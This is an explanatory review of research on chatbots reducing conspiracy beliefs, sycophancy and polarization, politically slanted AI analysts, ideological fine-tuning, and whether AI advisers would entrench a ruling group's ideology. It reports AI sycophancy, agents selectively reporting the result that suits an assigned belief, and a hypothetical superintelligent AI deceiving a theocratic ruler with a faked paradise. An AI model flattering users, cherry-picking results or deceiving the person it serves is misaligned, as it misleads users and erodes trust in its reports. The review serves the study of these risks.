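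The exact figures need some caution because *Science*, which published the paper, later issued an expression of concern. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan writes that the authors had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that problems with the public dataset made some reported values hard to reproduce. Retraction Watch reports in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that the authors maintain their findings hold up in a reanalysis. In September 2026 they corrected their data archive, Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Data from* (2024). It now gives 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of the original 2,190 participants, and still shows a reduction of about 20% that persists after two months. Later experiments also found substantial effects, though some were smaller.

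In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested why the dialogues work by changing one feature at a time in an experiment with 1,290 believers.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 points |
| Told the chatbot to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 points |
| Told the chatbot to keep its replies short | 13.8 points |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 points |
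| Warned people that the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Told the chatbot to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 points |

Only removing facts and argument made a clear difference. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, so tone and framing may still matter a little. A second experiment, with 903 people, replaced the conversation with a single message written for each person. Belief fell by 11.8 points after the message, compared with 14.6 after a full conversation and 1.4 after a chat about something else.

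The source of the facts seems to matter less. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the dialogues worked even when people thought they were talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concluded that chatbots succeed despite people knowing that they are AI. However, in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who had been led to see the chatbot as politically biased found it less persuasive. The stronger version of this treatment also made them less supportive of politicians using AI to gather information on policy.

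If cognitive ability helped people defend their beliefs, more able believers should be better at resisting these dialogues. The evidence is thin and points both ways. In the 2024 data, belief fell further among people who described themselves as more willing to revise their views in light of evidence. But they rated their willingness roughly 12 days after the conversation, so being persuaded could have influenced their answers. In the second 2026 experiment, the effect appeared slightly smaller among more educated people (p = 0.056), although education made no consistent difference in 2024. None of these analyses used numeracy or cognitive reflection.

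### When the belief is tied to politics or identity

In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tried the method within days of both the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the fatal shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Each time, they recruited people who suspected a conspiracy. Little evidence was available, especially about the man who shot at Trump, so the chatbot more often urged caution about what nobody yet knew.

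Talking to the chatbot lowered belief by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat did in both experiments (472 and 1,042 people). It also lowered belief by about 6 points more than a written list of the known facts did. Republicans believed the theories more strongly to begin with, but the researchers found no reliable difference between the parties in how far belief fell. People who had discussed the first attempt on Trump's life were less inclined to suspect a cover-up of a second one two months later, but discussing Kirk's death did not reduce suspicion about a later attack on a church in Michigan.

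In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found that the method also worked on older beliefs deeply rooted in religious and ethnic hostility. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues asked whether friends and family shared the participant's belief. Among the quarter of participants whose friends and family agreed most, the dialogue still lowered belief by 7.3 points more than an unrelated chat.

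This last result counts against the idea that group loyalty makes beliefs immune to evidence. It counts less strongly against Kahan's argument about incentives, because participants gave their ratings in private and did not have to tell relatives or a party that they had changed their minds. Most conspiracy theories are also not part of a party's programme, so people can give one up while keeping the rest of their politics.

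The same methods can push people towards falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then told the chatbot to argue either for it or against it. Ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. People thought the chatbot's arguments were stronger, and no more biased, when it promoted the theory than when it argued against it.

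Instructing the chatbot to use only accurate information cut the increase to 4.6 points and left the decrease at 11.0. GPT-5.2, a newer model, almost always refused to promote the theories. So truth has an advantage when developers or operators keep the chatbot accurate. Accurate claims could still mislead people somewhat, perhaps because a chatbot arguing for one side selects which ones to present, as in the model of a flatterer restricted to true data.

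### Chatbots compared with public deliberation

In the conspiracy experiments, the researchers decided in advance which way belief ought to move. Most political questions have no such standard, so *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares the influence of chatbots with that of deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, discusses proposals in small groups with people who may disagree, and questions experts from competing sides. The organizers measure participants' opinions before and after.

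Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and how chatbots should behave. They asked 4,088 Americans for their views on some of these proposals before and after a conversation with one of six leading models. Three quarters of participants discussed the proposals and the rest discussed travel. The researchers set the chatbots up as discussion partners and did not tell them to agree or persuade.

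Across the proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction after a chatbot conversation as it had after human deliberation. This held for American political issues (p = 0.02) and questions about chatbots (p = 0.01), but not among people who had talked about travel. On the political issues, the deliberative polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, but the chatbot conversations left it essentially unchanged (up 0.03, p = 0.71).

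Individual opinions also became slightly more spread out after the chatbot conversations, whereas they had become less spread out in the polls. The increase was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07), so it is not firm evidence that chatbots polarize people.

Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt suggest in their article about the project, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, that sycophancy may explain why the chatbots did not bring the parties together, but they have not tested this. Another possibility is that meeting opponents in person has an effect that information alone does not. A chatbot can tell users what the other side thinks without giving them any experience of dealing with reasonable people who hold those views.

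### More polite and further apart

One study suggests that chatbots can make political argument calmer without bringing positions closer. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed about 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum. They compared the three months before and after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with the same months a year earlier. They scored political slant from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) by counting phrases that one party used more than the other in Congress, such as "gun violence" among Democrats and "illegal immigrants" among Republicans.

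After the release, liberal authors' comments became more liberal and conservative authors' comments more conservative, each by about 0.003. Most comments score so close to zero that a shift this small would move a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Hostility and toxicity fell slightly in both groups.

Replies that looked AI-assisted tended to shift towards the slant of the comment they answered. They became more partisan when replying to an ally and more moderate when replying to an opponent, and the first effect was stronger. Wang and colleagues interpret this as sycophancy in public conversation. Hostility also declined in comments that looked human-written, perhaps because people adapted to a more polite forum.

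The evidence about AI's part in this is fairly weak. Wang and colleagues could not observe who used ChatGPT, so they relied partly on software that estimates whether a human wrote a text. It gave the average comment only a 29% chance of being human, even though most of the study period came before ChatGPT existed, so it must have misclassified much human writing. The measure of slant is also questionable. People who rarely posted wrote longer comments after ChatGPT's release, and more formal writing may contain more of the phrases politicians use, which could change the score without any change in opinion. The researchers stress that they measured what people posted, not what people believed.

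### Why the results differ from those of agreeable chatbots

Part of the difference comes from what researchers compare a sycophantic chatbot with. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the gap between the two sides was 0.18 standard deviations wider after advice from the more sycophantic chatbot than after advice from the ordinary one. Comparison with a group that received no advice showed that the more sycophantic chatbot had failed to moderate people, not that it had polarized them. Without that group, a researcher would have concluded that sycophancy polarizes people. Cheng and colleagues' result could also reflect a failure to moderate, since their experiment had no neutral chatbot.

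This cannot explain everything, because Rathje's agreeable chatbot made attitudes slightly more extreme even compared with a chat about pets. But neither experiment found that ordinary chatbots, which were not instructed to agree, generally polarize people.

The experiments also measured different things. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded decisions, many of them with real money at stake, so participants had a reason to use good advice. Rating one's support for gun control involves no money and can be a way of expressing loyalty. However, the ordinary chatbot moderated people about as much in tasks that depended on their preferences or moral views as in tasks with a correct answer, so a simple division between fact and preference would not explain the results.

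Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could have stronger effects where an identity, such as a political one, is at stake. None of the thirty tasks asked people to take their party's side, and few people have long-defended views on questions like how much to send a stranger. *DeliberationBench*, the closest test of ordinary chatbots on political questions, did not find the same moderation. The parties neither converged nor moved clearly apart.

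The chatbot may also have had less to add in politics. Most people already know the main arguments about taxes or guns, whereas a beginner can learn something about investing in three minutes. The conspiracy experiments are some evidence against this explanation, because the dialogues worked about as well on people who said they had often heard arguments against their theory. But those people may have heard only general objections, while the chatbot answered the specific evidence they gave.

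### Moving towards the chatbot's own view

A narrower gap can also mean that everyone has moved towards the chatbot's opinion. Suppose supporters of a policy rate it 8 out of 10 on average, and an equal number of opponents rate it 2. Each person then talks to a chatbot and moves a fifth of the way towards the chatbot's rating.

| Chatbot's own rating | Supporters afterwards | Opponents afterwards | Gap | Overall average |
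|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 6.0 |

The gap falls from 6 points to 4.8 in every row, whichever view the chatbot favours. In the last row, the chatbot favours an extreme view and makes supporters more extreme, but a researcher who measured only the gap would report that the chatbot had reduced polarization by a fifth.

When a task has a correct answer, researchers can use accuracy to distinguish learning from deference, and accuracy improved in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. For decisions about fairness or generosity, the narrower gap could mean either that people made better-informed choices or that they shifted together towards whatever the model tends to recommend.

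The six models in *DeliberationBench* influenced people in very similar ways. Kroner Dale and colleagues find this encouraging because no model seemed to have a distinctive effect. But models with the same political leaning would also produce similar results, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which ChatGPT tended to favour Democratic positions. Opinions also tended to move in the same direction as in deliberative polls, which is some reassurance because those polls gave people balanced information and the chance to question both sides. However, Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot could move opinions in that direction with faulty or one-sided arguments.

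## Language models given a political identity

The chatbots in the experiments so far mostly had no assigned politics. A party that wanted its own adviser could instruct an existing model to share its outlook, or train a model on its doctrine. Users might still expect such an adviser to get the numbers right. It is hard to test whether it does, because a model told to be a conservative can give conservative answers just by following that instruction. Researchers have to give the model data to interpret to find out whether the assigned view also distorts how it reads evidence.

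### Analysing data with an assigned belief

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave political identities to AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by writing and running code. In one part of the experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 analysed surveys of about 152,000 people to find out how immigration affects support for the welfare state. Each agent first read a short paragraph stating either an anti-immigration or a pro-immigration researcher's belief about the question. Miao and colleagues told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and did not tell any agent to look for a particular result.

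Each agent tried ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred to report. Pro-immigration agents tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, while anti-immigration agents tended to report that it reduces support. The two groups' estimates of the effect of a one-point rise in immigrants' share of the population differed by 2.0 percentage points on average. Human teams with opposing views had differed by 2.8 points when they analysed the same surveys for an earlier study. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years so that there was no real effect to find, the agents still differed by 0.8 points.

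Agents with opposing beliefs also disagreed about how coffee relates to health, social media to teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria to body weight. The researchers found a similar gap over immigration when they used GPT-5.4 instead.

In the first round, agents on opposite sides got nearly identical results. Their results diverged as they used earlier results to decide what to try next, and diverged further when they chose which result to report. In one case, two agents saw almost the same small negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent recorded it as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted it and planned to correct for them. That correction is good practice, and in this dataset it more often led to negative results. But only the agent whose position the estimate went against looked for a flaw in it, much as Taber and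 Lodge's students did with opposing arguments.

The choice of measure mattered too. Counting new arrivals made a positive result more likely, and counting immigrants already in the country made a negative one more likely. Pro-immigration agents counted new arrivals more often.

A reader of the final reports would have struggled to notice any of this. A separate AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the analyses. In a smaller sample, 78% of the analyses were cleared by most of the human experts who rated them, though this figure is rough because the experts often disagreed. More importantly, the reviewers saw only a summary of the reported analysis, not the 99 that the agent had set aside.

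These agents had a belief but no party whose approval they needed, so their behaviour is closer to confirmation bias than to identity-protective cognition. A strong prior belief can justify some distrust of a surprising estimate, but a user who treats the result an agent chose as independent evidence counts that belief twice. Telling the agents to be rigorous did not prevent this bias, but the experiment cannot show whether it helped because every agent received the same instruction.

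Miao and colleagues propose checking a reported result against the whole range of analyses that someone could reasonably have run. Their "m-value" is twice the share of those analyses that came out at least as far to the same side:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share at or below the result, share at or above it)

If two analyses in a hundred gave a result as high as the reported one, m is 0.04, and the reported result counts as unusual. The range of results comes from the agents' record of everything they tried. When the researchers applied this check to the human teams, 40% of the statistically significant results had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 17% of the agents' significant results. But this partly compares results that people chose to report with everything the agents tried, and the range depends on which beliefs and models the researchers used to generate it.

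### Holding a belief and looking for support

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) found a much weaker effect of belief. They ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on three questions: whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, whether AI help slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely. Telling the AI analysts that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference to how often they supported it. Instructions to look for supporting results had a far larger effect. Depending on the question, the share of analysts supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher among those strongly urged to confirm it than among those told it was implausible.

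An AI auditor read the full record of each analysis and rejected more than half of those from analysts told to seek confirmation, and just over a fifth of the rest. Excluding the rejected analyses narrowed the differences but did not remove them. Access to the full record therefore helps, at least when analysts openly search for a desired result.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Miao's agents barely differed in their first round and diverged only as they kept searching, and each had to make a hundred attempts. Bertran's analysts decided for themselves how much to explore. A stated belief may have little effect on one quick analysis but a much larger effect on a long search. Specifying in advance exactly what the agents had to estimate doesn't explain the difference between the studies, because Miao and colleagues still found a gap when they did this.

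In practice, a committed user may well ask an adviser to find evidence for their party's position. That request is closer to Bertran's stronger instruction than to a statement of belief.

### Repeating human experiments on models

Models without an assigned identity do not respond to political pressure as people do. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four American studies, which had 8,558 participants, with ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and Qwen. They gave the models the same information and questions, then correlated the models' average answers across the experimental conditions with people's. A correlation of 1 would mean that both sets of averages followed the same order.

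| Subject of the human study | What influenced people | Closest match by any model |
|---|---|---|
| A 2007 energy law | Expecting to justify their party affiliation | 0.53 |
| Fracking and carbon nanotubes | Politicized claims about the science | 0.50 |
| Oil drilling and the DREAM Act, an immigration bill | Reading that the parties were far apart | 0.31 |
| Tax cuts and an education bill | Party endorsements, polarization and personal stakes | 0.22 |

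Most matches were weaker than these. The models were also less consistent than people. People who rated the arguments for a policy as stronger than those against it tended strongly to support it more, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.90 in the two studies that measured this. The correlations for GPT-4o mini were 0.53 and 0.39. Asking it to explain its reasoning raised them to 0.79 and 0.65, but did not make its opinions follow the human pattern.

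Seven of the ten models refused to answer so often that the researchers had to exclude them from at least one of the four comparisons, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from all four. The results therefore apply mainly to older and smaller models.

A prompt to justify one's party affiliation gives a model with no party little to justify, so Pate and colleagues' result does not show that models are fair-minded. They contrast it with earlier work on models that did have assigned traits, including *Persona-assigned large language models exhibit human-like motivated reasoning* (2025), by Dash and three co-authors. Assigning an identity can bias a model without making it a good stand-in for a human partisan. When Pate and colleagues gave some models a party, an age, an income and other traits for the fracking and nanotube study, the answers changed but still did not resemble people's.

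### Playing the part of a partisan

Other experiments measure only how a model plays its role. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) told six small models to act as a typical, left-leaning or right-leaning social media user. Each model then rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine. Half the tweets used slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear.

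| Average endorsement | Typical user | Left-leaning user | Right-leaning user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets with persuasion techniques | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Tweets without them | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The gap between the partisan roles was about one point for tweets with persuasion techniques and close to zero for the rest. The pattern was similar but weaker for news extracts. These scores reflect how the models portray partisans' behavior on social media. They don't show that anything persuaded the models, or that a model in a partisan role would misjudge a fact.

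Larger models are generally better at playing such roles. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven models answer a 62-item political questionnaire as 200,000 invented personas. The smallest models' answers covered 14–35% of the range of positions on the test, while the largest models' answers covered up to 49%. When the researchers added a left-libertarian label to the personas, three of the four smallest models moved right on economic questions, but all the largest moved as intended.

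Giving a model a partisan persona also does little to stop it from shifting its answers towards the user's views. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested five models with assigned personas on 450 political dilemmas. The persona changed how far left or right a model's answers started, but had limited effect on how much the user's stated opinion or identity then shifted them.

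### Reasoning towards an assigned opinion

Developers can train a model's step-by-step reasoning to support an assigned opinion, though one might expect such reasoning to weaken its adherence to that opinion. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) trained separate models to answer political questions as 18 Swiss candidates, six German parties and 21 American voters would. The models first learned from written arguments paired with the right answers. They then wrote their own reasons and were rewarded when their final answer matched that of the person or party.

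The practice stage raised the largest model's score on unseen questions from 67.6 to 70.7 out of 100 for the Swiss candidates, from 51.9 to 53.2 for the German parties and from 39.2 to 45.4 for the American voters. Random answers would score 50 on the Swiss questions and 33 on the others. The gains are modest, and one smaller model got worse at imitating the Americans. Models also tended to imitate left-wing people better than right-wing ones. Because the first stage already included written arguments, the gains reflect the benefit of the reward more than that of reasoning.

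The reward depended on the conclusion, not the soundness of the argument, so the training gave the model what Kunda calls a directional goal. Before training to imitate a right-wing American, one model wrote that unequal chances in life were a serious problem because everyone deserves an equal shot. Afterwards it wrote that some inequality is needed to reward hard work, and that people need only basic necessities and opportunities to improve themselves. This is a reasonable way to imitate someone's values, but the same reward applied to factual questions would train a model to rationalize.

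Reasoning can also shift a model's answers when nobody has assigned it an opinion. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning moved models' expressed values towards tradition, order and achievement, instead of strengthening all their values equally.

### Whether more capable models are less affected

Early models made crude mistakes when assigned a persona. In *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), ChatGPT-3.5 scored 33% lower on average on reasoning tests when told to be a physically disabled person than when told to be an able-bodied one, though the persona was irrelevant to the questions. Newer models may well avoid such errors, but Miao's results with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 show that a competent analysis can still be slanted.

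Bertran's results suggest that greater capability can make a model's analyses more careful under neutral instructions, but perhaps also make the model better at following instructions that push for a particular result. Under neutral instructions, the auditor rejected 5% of Sonnet 4.5's analyses, compared with 29% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. When the instructions strongly urged confirmation, the rejection rate rose to 48% for Sonnet and 32% for Haiku.

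Political cues can also affect the newest models tested. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), the political identity belonged to the user rather than the model. Researchers stored a note in the memory of six AI agents saying that the user was a Republican. The first three sources that the agents cited shifted to the right, by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. Individually, only GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra showed a statistically significant shift. The cited sources had leaned left to begin with, so the shift may have made some lists more balanced, but the user's party is a poor reason for an adviser to change which evidence it presents.

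It is unclear whether the distortion is shrinking with each generation of models. Pate and colleagues gave the same material to older and newer models from the same families, but mostly without an assigned identity, and several of the newer models refused to answer too often to allow a comparison. Neither Miao's nor Bertran's experiment compared successive generations. The size of the distortion probably also depends on the task. A model that never gets the arithmetic wrong has little room for bias when it reads a table with one correct answer, like the one about gun control. But most policy questions allow many defensible analyses, and a more skilled model can more easily find one that suits its assigned identity. Each of Miao's agents made its hundred attempts in about 15 minutes for $1.68.

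### Training a doctrine into a model

The distorted analyses described above all came from instructions. Training can spread a political slant further, as Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) found in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with sober, defensible answers that leaned either right or left. The trained models also moved right or left on criminal justice, the environment and even holiday planning. When the researchers instead showed the ordinary model five of the same answers as examples, it moved nearly as far on economics but much less on other subjects. Telling the ordinary model to be an economist who valued market efficiency changed its tone more than its ideology.

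The trained models sometimes expressed views that went well beyond their training data. On eight open questions about social groups, 28% of the answers from the model trained on right-leaning economics contained extreme views, compared with none from the original model. Most of the trained models scored within one percentage point of the original on a mathematics test, so a check of general ability would not have revealed the change.

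The slant can affect how a model responds to false claims. Graham and colleagues trained another model on accurate food-safety advice written in the style of a wellness magazine. Afterwards, it challenged users' dangerous delusions less firmly, and its average pushback score fell from 0.74 to 0.58. Since the advice was accurate, the style alone must have caused the drop.

Training does not always produce a coherent ideology. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), researchers expected models trained to prefer coastal or southern American teams to adopt the politics of those regions. The models' political answers changed, but not in a clear partisan direction. In Graham's experiments, mixing in ordinary training data halved the shift in the left-leaning model and removed most of it in the right-leaning one.

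Neither study asked its trained models to analyse a dataset, so it remains unclear whether a doctrine instilled by training distorts the reading of evidence more than an instruction does. Distortion from training would be harder to check for, because a user would need the original model or an independent one for comparison, whereas they could check the effect of an instruction by deleting it and running the analysis again.

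## Whether the findings carry over to a ruling group with AI advisers

Suppose a group with a firm ideology takes control of a state and acquires AI advisers that reason far better than any of its members. The argument that reflection would then entrench the group's convictions, making them more certain and harder for contrary evidence to move, has four premises:

1. The group still wants its ideology vindicated after it has taken power.
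2. Additional reasoning serves that wish.
3. The group's advisers add skill but no independent check.
4. Nothing outside the group forces it to correct its errors.

If each of the four premises had an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 24%. But a group that badly wants vindication will probably also choose agreeable advisers and silence its critics. If there were a 70% chance that the group wanted vindication, and this wish gave each of the other three premises an independent 90% chance, the chance that all four were true would be 51%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why the group's motives matter so much.

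Entrenchment could also happen without motivated reasoning. In models of sycophantic chatbots, even a user with no preferred conclusion could become certain of something false.

### Whether rulers would still want vindication

Researchers who regard ideological fanaticism as a long-term danger argue that fanatics would still want vindication after victory and reflection. They describe a fanatic as someone who is certain of a doctrine, divides the world into good and evil people, and accepts any amount of violence to serve the doctrine. They think Hitler, Lenin and Mao were probably fanatics years before they took power. If so, they did not hold their convictions merely to win power, and winning it gave them no reason to stop believing.

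One hope is that an AI could serve a ruler's idealized preferences, meaning what he would want if he knew more and had reflected longer. The added knowledge and reflection should correct a fanatic's errors. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called an early version of this idea coherent extrapolated volition. In his version, the AI also takes into account what people would choose if their character were closer to the one they aspire to.

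The researchers on fanaticism doubt that they would. Many fanatics reject the idea that learning more should change their beliefs, because they think nobody can improve on the word of God. They may also wish to be more devout and unwavering rather than better informed. Two parts of Yudkowsky's formula would then conflict. Knowing more would expose the believer to contrary evidence, while becoming the person he wished he were would make him better at resisting it. The formula doesn't settle which effect would be larger.

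Yudkowsky once suggested that terrorists who could build a superintelligence that followed their intentions might also be humble enough to let it look beyond their own commandments. But a group could steal the technology without having that humility. Nazi Germany built advanced rockets, and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons, without either regime becoming more open-minded.

Some people who are not fanatics also put other things before evidence. In a 2020 study by Gordon Pennycook and others, about 19% of participants leaned towards rejecting principles such as always considering evidence against one's beliefs. In the World Values Survey, 30% of Americans said they would side with their religion if it conflicted with science. People who endorse following the evidence may still fail to do it, but these answers suggest that not everyone would choose an adviser that put truth first.

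But the claim about fanatics is partly a matter of definition. If a fanatic is someone who refuses to change his mind, then naturally reflection would not change it. The factual question is how many members of a ruling group fit that description. The same researchers accept that many followers of fanatical movements merely conform or see an opportunity, and that many fanatics can eventually reform.

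### A theocratic leader with a superintelligent AI

The main example is the leader of a theocratic state who, in 2040, obtains a superintelligent AI whose task is to do what he really wants. He has overseen the torture and execution of thousands of people and sponsored terrorist organizations. He has also let his men rape female political prisoners before executing them, to ensure that the women would be damned.

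An AI adviser trying to work out what is in a religious ruler's interests might begin with the choices he has made. These suggest that he values enforcing his interpretation of his religion above everything else, and they give little sign that he values finding out whether it is true. The AI might then consider that, to accept the truth, he would have to admit that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities and that his enemies had been largely right. Ordinary people resist admitting much smaller mistakes. An AI trying to serve his interests might therefore spare him the truth and change the world to fit his beliefs.

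Some fanatics have already tried to change the world to fit a prophecy. Yigal Amir murdered the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, apparently in part because he wanted biblical predictions to come true. ISIS spent resources on holding Dabiq, a town of little strategic value, because a prophecy placed a final battle there. A superintelligent AI could go much further by building the paradise that the leader's scriptures describe and letting him think that God had made it.

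But the leader presumably wants to obey God, so a paradise faked by a machine would fail by his own standards. Believers usually value a doctrine because they think it is correct. Lenin wrote in 1913 that Marxist doctrine "is omnipotent because it is true". Such a person wants to be right as well as to feel vindicated, and an AI that deceived him would satisfy only the second wish.

A lot also depends on whether the AI shows the leader evidence against his faith before asking what he wants. If it first asks whether he wants to see the evidence, he will probably refuse. If he sees it first, he may give a different answer, which comes closer to what idealized preferences are supposed to be. The example therefore shows more about an AI that protects its user's comfort than about how reflection would affect him. The worry is still realistic, because a leader who controls the AI can refuse to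 look at the evidence.

The researchers on fanaticism suggest that one way round the refusal is to tell the believer that if he is right, more knowledge can only vindicate him. This might persuade someone who sincerely expects to be proved right. But he might then fit each unwelcome fact into his existing view, which fanatics are often good at doing.

### Fanatics, conquerors and careerists

Some rulers with an ideology aren't fanatics. A pure conqueror, for example, wants to rule but doesn't need to think his enemies are evil. He could in principle be open to reflection and compromise, because neither would take away what he cares about most.

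It can be hard to tell rulers who have an ideology from those who don't. Genghis Khan is the usual example of a conqueror without an ideology, and the early Mongol Empire tolerated many religions. Yet some historians think he came to believe the supreme deity Tengri had destined him to rule the world. Ruling parties also contain many people who joined for their careers. A Pew analysis in 2023 found that 40% of Chinese Communist Party members believed in feng shui, which is hard to reconcile with Marxist materialism.

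In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson gives an argument for optimism that applies mainly to conquerors. Ruthless people often mistreat others because it helps them get something. Someone who already rules the world and has advanced technology and material abundance has less to gain from this, so he might behave better once his power is secure. Davidson treats this as only one consideration, and also warns that the people most willing to seize power are likely to be worse than average and that humans may harm others out of sadism or revenge. He leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

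The table shows how reflection and security might affect different rulers.

| Ruler | Main wish | What honest reflection threatens | Likely effect of secure power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanatic | To see the doctrine proved right and enforced | The doctrine, and with it a sense of purpose | More freedom to punish supposed enemies |
| Conqueror | To rule | Little, unless ruling turns out not to be worth it | Fewer practical reasons to mistreat people |
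| Careerist | Rank and safety | Little in private, but a great deal if colleagues find out | Depends on whether promotion still requires loyalty |

The argument for entrenchment is strongest in the case of a fanatic. Davidson's point does not help much there, because a fanatic who thinks heretics deserve to suffer has a reason to hurt them even when he gains nothing by it. Even when security makes a ruler kinder, it does not necessarily make his beliefs more accurate.

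### Whether more reasoning would serve the wish

Most of the experiments are evidence against the premise that more reasoning serves people's wish to be proved right. In the best test with the gun-control table, numeracy helped people reach unwelcome answers about as much as welcome ones. Danish councillors did become more biased when they had to justify their answers, but American judges showed no clear bias on questions of law.

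These results may not apply to fanatics, who were probably rare in the samples. Suppose that 5% of participants were fanatics whose bias grew by 20 percentage points with numeracy, and that numeracy didn't affect anyone else's bias. The average bias would grow by only one point. Even the large 2023 replication could have missed an effect several times that size. The experiments are good evidence about ordinary partisans, but a ruling group might consist largely of fanatics.

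Most of the experiments asked people what some data showed or whether a claim was true. An ideology also contains ultimate aims, which its followers value for their own sake. Bayes' theorem has no term for what a person wants, so evidence can correct a follower's beliefs without changing those aims.

Suppose a ruling party bans a minority religion on the grounds that its followers are plotting against the state and that a nation ought to have a single faith. An adviser then finds overwhelming evidence that there is no plot. If the party cared only about the plot, it should now lift the ban, even though none of its aims have changed. If it cared mainly about having a single faith, the evidence gives it little reason to do so.

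The best argument that AI advisers would correct a ruling group is that ideologies often depend on factual claims. Nazi ideology, for example, included false theories about race, and many movements use conspiracy theories to identify their enemies. Good advisers would expose these falsehoods, and conversations with chatbots have reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories. A ruling group could become much less dangerous by learning the facts, even if it never reconsidered its ultimate aims.

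But a group that loses one reason for a policy may find another, as experienced Danish councillors did when they disliked the figures. An adviser could guard against this by asking the party, before investigating the plot, whether it would lift the ban if there turned out to be no plot. An honest answer would show how much the party's position depended on the facts.

Correcting factual errors may not change some aims. The research on fanaticism included a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries about extreme punishment, and the analysis covered the 1,084 whose answers passed its checks. Depending on the country, between 11% and 25% supported creating a hell and also said, in separate questions, that punishment should last forever and that at least 1% of people deserved unbearable pain forever. Many people probably answered these strange hypothetical questions carelessly, and the samples were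 not representative. But any who meant it wanted suffering for its own sake, and correcting their factual errors might only change whom they wanted to punish.

People's aims sometimes depend on what they believe to be true. A person may want a law enforced only because he thinks God commanded it, and might stop wanting it if he lost that belief. Or he might have disliked the people it punishes all along and used the command as an excuse. The experiments provide little evidence about which is more common. Ordinary chatbots did moderate people's choices about generosity and fairness, but few participants had deep doctrinal commitments about how to divide small sums of money.

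### What changes when a voter becomes a ruler

A ruler's errors have consequences, unlike those of the voter in Kahan's argument, so he should have a stronger reason to want the truth. But other people often bear those consequences. The Great Leap Forward, Mao's ideologically driven attempt to industrialize China, led to one of the deadliest famines in history, yet Mao stayed in power until he died.

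Rulers have a stronger incentive to be accurate when their own power is at stake. Soviet leaders wanted nuclear weapons that worked, and Marxist theory was no help in building them. Fanatical regimes have often allowed practical, evidence-based thinking in fields such as weapons research while enforcing their doctrine elsewhere. However, Nazi Germany's nuclear programme failed partly because the regime rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics".

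AI advisers could make it easier to keep these areas apart. A leader could ask one system for an honest assessment of his missiles and another for a flattering history of his party, and he would not have to put the same question to both. He might become much better informed about how to achieve his aims without ever examining the aims themselves.

Two of the arguments for correction also depend on opposite conditions. Davidson's argument applies to secure rulers, because they have less reason to mistreat people, while the argument from weapons research applies to insecure rulers, because they need accurate information to survive. As a ruler becomes safer, he has fewer practical reasons to persecute his rivals, but also fewer to find out where he is wrong.

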